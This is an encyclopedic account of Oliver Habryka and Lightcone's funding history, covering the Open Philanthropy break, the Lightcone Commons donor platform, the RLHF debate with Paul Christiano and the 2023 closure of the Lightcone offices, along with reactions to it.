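Lightcone lost Open Philanthropy's funding because Good Ventures, the donor behind it, decided in 2024 to leave a handful of areas that made up less than 5 per cent of its yearly giving. One of these was building up the rationality community, which Good Ventures would no longer fund even where it was only a fraction of an organisation's work. In *(The) Lightcone is nothing without its people*, Habryka wrote that Good Ventures would accept no further recommendations to fund Lightcone. Open Philanthropy apologised to the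 affected grantees and admitted that relying so heavily on one donor was a structural risk.

This decision affected LessWrong, which the 2023 exit grant had spared. Habryka believed most of Open Philanthropy's AI safety staff still wanted to fund the forum. Moskovitz said that many people there did agree with Habryka and disagree with him. He also said he wanted these causes to have more donors, and he took much of the responsibility for time already lost.

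Lightcone turned to the public for donations. Habryka's Manifund appeal had raised about $82,000 of its $1 million goal by the spring of 2025, but a larger appeal at the end of 2024 went much better. He asked for $3 million to get through the next year. Of that, $2 million was for interest on Lighthaven, because Lightcone had put off one payment. Lightcone used about $3.1 million of donations in 2025 and raised almost exactly that much. It needed about $2 million more for 2026, and Habryka expected to shut Lightcone down if he raised less than $1.4 million. By then, most donations came from private individuals.

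Moskovitz returned in 2026 as a user of one of Habryka's projects. Habryka's *Lightcone Commons* (2026) introduced a platform on which donors choose projects themselves or follow evaluators they trust. When two donors want to fund the same project, they split the cost in proportion to their total giving in the round. If one brings $10 million and the other $5 million, and both want to give a project $300,000, the first pays $200,000 and the second $100,000.

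Habryka's tentative list of funding for the first round included about $5 million from Moskovitz, with $10 million over the first year if the round went well; $10 million from Tallinn if others matched it; and about $2 million from the LTFF. Donors could still withdraw when he published the list. Lightcone Commons has since settled the round's grants.

This money is for other people's projects, and Moskovitz keeps control over where his share goes. Lightcone would receive at most $150,000 of his $5 million through its 3 per cent platform fee. Its last award from Open Philanthropy was worth about ten times that a year.

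## What did Habryka say about Open Philanthropy and AI companies before the break?

In 2019 Habryka treated Open Philanthropy's support as a point in an organisation's favour. By early 2023 he regretted how much of his community depended on Open Philanthropy's money, and he doubted that the community had been good for the world. He was harsher about the leading AI companies. He was still making grants for the LTFF at the time and running an organisation that Open Philanthropy helped fund. Most of the criticism dates from the first three months of 2023, and there is little record of what he said in earlier years.

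### Early remarks, 2019 to 2022

In the spring 2019 grant report, Habryka listed Open Philanthropy first among the MIRI funders he trusted. He found the views of other backers, such as the investor Peter Thiel, interesting but did not necessarily trust them. He treated the trusted funders' support as evidence in MIRI's favor but relied more on his own opinion of its work. He also admired MIRI's staff for having worked on alignment before the field offered money, status or a stable social life. In 2023 he worried about the effects that money and status had since had.

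Habryka gave his view of capabilities research when he explained a $10,000 grant to Orpheus Lummis, who wanted to study independently before starting a doctorate in machine learning. Habryka feared that a conventional academic path would push people straight into capabilities research. He generally thought such research had negative value "even for people concerned about safety", though he said he was somewhat uncertain.

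Habryka did not name any company, and he wasn't hostile to people who worked with AI companies. In the same report, he counted Alex Turner's collaboration with the safety team at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, in Turner's favour. He also praised Robert Miles for making videos that did not divide machine-learning researchers into good and bad.

Few of his public statements about particular AI companies have turned up from the next three years, but he did criticise CEA. He did so in October 2021, in a discussion of Leverage Research, a secretive group whose former members had described being harmed there. Habryka thought Leverage was much worse than MIRI or CFAR, but he wrote that CEA had also controlled its public image in harmful ways, and that both CEA and Leverage had made legal threats against people around him. He apologised for giving so little specific evidence against Leverage.

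In December 2022, Habryka guessed that policies to slow AI research would be fairly popular with American voters, but he stressed that nobody had good data.

### The argument over ChatGPT

OpenAI had released ChatGPT a few weeks earlier. It had trained the system partly with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate a model's answers and training makes the model more likely to give answers people prefer. Paul Christiano had worked on RLHF as safety research from 2017 to 2020, and he defended that work on LessWrong in January 2023.

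Habryka replied that RLHF had removed an obstacle to selling AI products, and he credited it with most of ChatGPT's success. His best guess was that ChatGPT alone had done as much for capabilities research as roughly $10 billion of investment, by raising OpenAI's value and starting a race between Google and Microsoft.

Christiano thought this was far too high. In his view, ChatGPT took off because it was easy to use and most people had not noticed how good the underlying models already were. He thought they would have found out sooner or later. He also thought that training on examples of good conversations would have worked about as well, and that somebody would have developed RLHF anyway.

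Habryka then explained his figure, guessing that total AI investment in 2023 would be $200 billion to $500 billion. About half of that could vary from year to year, and perhaps half of the variation depended on which products succeeded. That left $50 billion to $125 billion, so he was attributing 8 to 20 per cent of it to ChatGPT. Christiano had been thinking of a much smaller total and said he could probably accept $10 billion on this definition.

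They still disagreed about how far ChatGPT's release had brought human-level AI forward. Christiano estimated one to four weeks, and Habryka estimated eight to sixteen. Their estimates were at most a few months apart, a much smaller disagreement than it had seemed from the first exchange.

Habryka worried more about the number of companies in the race. He considered Google and Microsoft less careful than the people then leading the AI laboratories, though he said this was hardly an endorsement of the laboratories. Christiano thought there was a better argument that safety researchers had done harm by helping to train language models, whatever technique they used.

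### Why shared money draws people to one place

Daniel Filan, an AI safety researcher, interviewed Habryka for his podcast, The Filan Cabinet, in February 2023. Filan began by disclosing that he had received money from the LTFF and could use Lightcone's offices for free. He later mentioned that FTX had paid for him to visit the Bahamas.

Habryka said that much of what happened in Berkeley was "downstream of the Open Philanthropy project's funding", and that a little came from the FTX Future Fund. He argued that when a community shares a pool of money, someone has to decide how to spend it, and everyone wants to be where that happens. People expect their own group to lose out if they are absent, and he thought they were right. Moving away is especially hard for charities, because they have no income from customers and need the same few funders wherever they go. He compared this with the United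 Nations, whose members are independent but whose headquarters has to be somewhere and gives that place extra influence.

Filan asked whether such concentration was inevitable, since a few large firms dominate consulting and many restaurants belong to chains. Habryka answered that big cities usually contain many subcultures. He wanted Berkeley to have lots of groups of 10 to 20 people, each with strong opinions and its own money, trading and negotiating with one another. Instead, people who wanted to belong felt they had to get into one of two large offices, one of which Lightcone had opened. He called this one of his biggest regrets.

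The argument would hold even if Open Philanthropy chose every grant well. Habryka blamed his own work as well as the funding. The argument is better at explaining why people gather near a funder than at showing what they lose by doing so. He said more about the losses that March, when a reader asked why some researchers thought more clearly away from Berkeley. He felt strong pressure in Berkeley to adopt certain views and display "good judgement", and he thought the pressure had grown worse since FTX's collapse made money scarcer.

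In *Akash's Shortform*, Akash similarly reported finding it easier to criticise AI companies, and strategies that the companies and Open Philanthropy endorsed, after spending more time in London and Washington. Akash acknowledged that someone who moved in the other direction might have felt the same. The post listed Habryka first among people who had openly criticised the companies with little to gain from it.

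Habryka's partial remedy was to make it safer to leave a job. He thought people reasoned more honestly when they could quit and still meet their basic needs. But he doubted this would be enough for people who cared deeply about a mission, because they would still lose the chance to achieve it if they quit.

### CEA and FTX

Habryka was much angrier about CEA than about Open Philanthropy. He told Filan that he had been depressed for a year and a half at CEA, and that in retrospect the culture was "a precursor to what happened at FTX". He said some of his colleagues had secretly answered to managers at Leverage and lied about it. He guessed that CEA had announced its merger with the donation charity Giving What We Can during the week of a big conference so that people would be too busy to object. He described CEA's chief executive at the time, the philosopher Will MacAskill, as mostly absent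 and busy promoting books.

After talking to MacAskill, Habryka withdrew some of these comments. He now thought it inaccurate to say that MacAskill had not done his job, since MacAskill had been working on the merger, fundraising and a reorganisation of the staff. MacAskill had also scheduled the announcement himself and was fairly confident that the date was not tactical. Habryka stood by most of his other comments.

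Habryka almost certainly wrote a comment in a forum discussion of the interview that described CEA as "much less of a deceptive environment" after Open Philanthropy "stepped in and fired a bunch of people", though still dysfunctional. This was his clearest praise of Open Philanthropy that year. The commenter mentions having organised EA Global in 2015, and Habryka later corrected the same claim. He had learned that Nick Beckstead, a CEA trustee who also worked at Open Philanthropy, had dismissed the staff mostly on his own initiative. Open Philanthropy became more involved later, during the search for a new chief executive.

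Filan doubted that FTX counted as an EA organisation, since its business was cryptocurrency trading. Habryka pointed out that the Future Fund's staff spent about half their time in FTX's offices in the Bahamas. He thought the fund could not have made a grant that FTX's chief executive, Sam Bankman-Fried, opposed. This is good evidence that the fund was close to the company, but it doesn't show that CEA's culture had anything to do with the fraud.

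One suggestion after the collapse was to name ten people in EA whom everyone could trust. Habryka thought this would have made things worse, because anyone who wanted money or influence would have tried to win those ten people's endorsement. This resembles his argument about funding, that power held by a few people attracts others who want to use it.

Later in 2023 Habryka wrote that he had been concerned about FTX before it collapsed but too intimidated to share his concerns widely. He called this one of the worst mistakes of his career. This account is his own recollection, and no public warning from him before the collapse has turned up.

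In the interview, Habryka accused OpenAI of "memetic warfare", meaning that it had used its publicity to change what people understood by "AI safety" and "AI alignment". He thought that by calling its own models aligned, OpenAI had made older writing about alignment seem to support something quite different. He partly blamed the field, whose members had looked around 2015 for a name that wouldn't alarm people and had chosen terms vague enough for a company to redefine.

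### Why Lightcone closed its offices

Lightcone opened shared offices in August 2021 for people working on AI risk and related causes. The offices cost about $3 million in total, and between 500 and 600 people used them before they closed on 24 March 2023. Ten days before the closure, Habryka and Pace (2023) published the messages they had written to the offices' users in January to explain the decision, in *Shutting Down the Lightcone Offices*. They had written the messages quickly and bluntly, for colleagues.

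Habryka had justified the offices on the assumption that effective altruists, rationalists and alignment researchers were roughly on track to solve the world's most important problems. If so, it made sense to help nearly all of them do more. He had doubted that assumption even before FTX collapsed, and the collapse greatly increased his doubts. He now thought that growing this community was too likely to be harmful to justify the effort and money. But he respected many of the people involved, and he thought that in many futures, maybe most, he would return to building the same community.

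His worries about AI companies contributed to the decision. He said the community had played "a pretty substantial role" in the founding of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, and he would have felt better if none of them existed, though he was "quite uncertain". He described Anthropic's plan as doing a lot of capabilities research, earning a seat at the table and then behaving better than its rivals when AI became dangerous. He said the plan wasn't doomed but relied on trusting Anthropic's leaders, and he felt barely more able to judge their character than that of FTX's leaders. Without that trust, he saw Anthropic as one more competitor in an arms race.

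The post also included a list of worries that Habryka had written in October 2022, before FTX collapsed. He thought the community should probably try to delay AI, even if that led to conflict with AI companies. Much alignment research looked to him like capabilities research, and he suspected that people found it useful to present their work as both. He thought a substantial share of alignment researchers were mainly trying to make the field look legitimate. Influential people had asked him to delete or moderate LessWrong posts, including some arguing that OpenAI did not take alignment very seriously.

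He turned the same suspicion on himself. He feared he had made LessWrong so respectable that people no longer felt free to discuss some subjects there. He also wondered whether he simply disliked seeing his social circle become more professional and was inventing grander reasons for it.

Pace, Habryka's colleague at Lightcone, said he had counted major funding from Open Philanthropy or FTX as a sign of good standing when deciding whom to admit to the offices. Over the last year, such considerations had dominated his choices, and he had increasingly admitted people whose work he did not think highly of. Lightcone itself had thus given the funders' decisions more weight.

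### How people replied

No direct defence of central funding has turned up in the replies. The closest was a comment from someone who had used the offices during a training programme and said they had learned more than three times as fast with so many alignment researchers around. Another commenter believed that the organisations in the offices had found money for new offices within weeks, from the same funders that supported Lightcone. If so, Habryka had changed what Lightcone did without making the community any less centralised. Open Philanthropy's separation from EA Funds that August showed that it was hardly defending concentration either.

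A former Oxford philosopher made a stronger defense of CEA, pointing out that CEA and MacAskill had helped to build the parts of EA that fund global health and animal welfare, and that donations for malaria prevention had saved many lives. By Habryka's own account, the rationalists had probably sped up a technology that he thought might kill everyone, and the commenter saw little reason to treat them as the good side of the movement. This is a serious objection to the way Pace had divided up the community. It is somewhat less serious for Habryka, because his list of things that might have been harmful began with ones he was close to.

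Some readers questioned how much the community had done for the AI companies. One agreed about Anthropic but wanted better evidence about OpenAI, because people meeting at EA conferences did not show that OpenAI would not have existed without the community. The same reader had found that people in the offices strongly disapproved of speeding up AI. Another thought Habryka meant that the community might have brought human-level AI forward by more than ten years. Habryka called that very unlikely, with a chance of perhaps 3 per cent, because within a decade hardware would have become cheap enough for someone else to try the same methods. One commenter estimated five years.

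A commenter called Thomas defended safety work inside the companies, guessing that only 10 to 20 per cent of the field was mainly trying to make alignment look legitimate. Habryka put practically all of DeepMind's safety work in that category, though he thought the people there meant well.

Rohin Shah, who worked at DeepMind, replied that a good part of its safety work, especially his own, did aim to persuade others, and he stood by it. But he thought it "pretty wild" to describe all of it that way. His colleagues were also studying how to supervise AI systems on tasks that people struggle to check, and how to understand what happens inside a model. Habryka answered that he had meant people's motives rather than how they spent their time, and that he had formed his view largely from talking to Shah. Shah was surprised and thought Habryka had misunderstood him. This makes Habryka's claim about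 DeepMind look weak. Another commenter added that convincing colleagues at an AI company that the danger is real is a reasonable aim, as long as nobody confuses it with solving the problem.

Habryka was milder about Anthropic in this thread than in the messages. He said most of its staff worked on capabilities, partly to give its safety researchers the best models to study, but more to gain influence over the other companies. He didn't think that goal was crazy. One reader thought he had overlooked the simpler motive of building powerful AI before anyone else.

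Habryka does not seem to have told safety-minded people in these years to refuse safety jobs at AI companies, but others used his words to argue for that. *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research* gives his worry about Anthropic as one reason why the careers charity 80,000 Hours should warn people about safety jobs at Anthropic and OpenAI.

In late 2023, after the closure, Habryka and OliviaJ discussed the AI company Conjecture's accusation that many people in AI alignment were lying, in *Integrity in AI Governance and Advocacy*. OliviaJ thought Conjecture had made good points about how people who hide their full beliefs make honesty harder for everyone else. Habryka expected the conversation to move on to how far people in the field should coordinate as a group.
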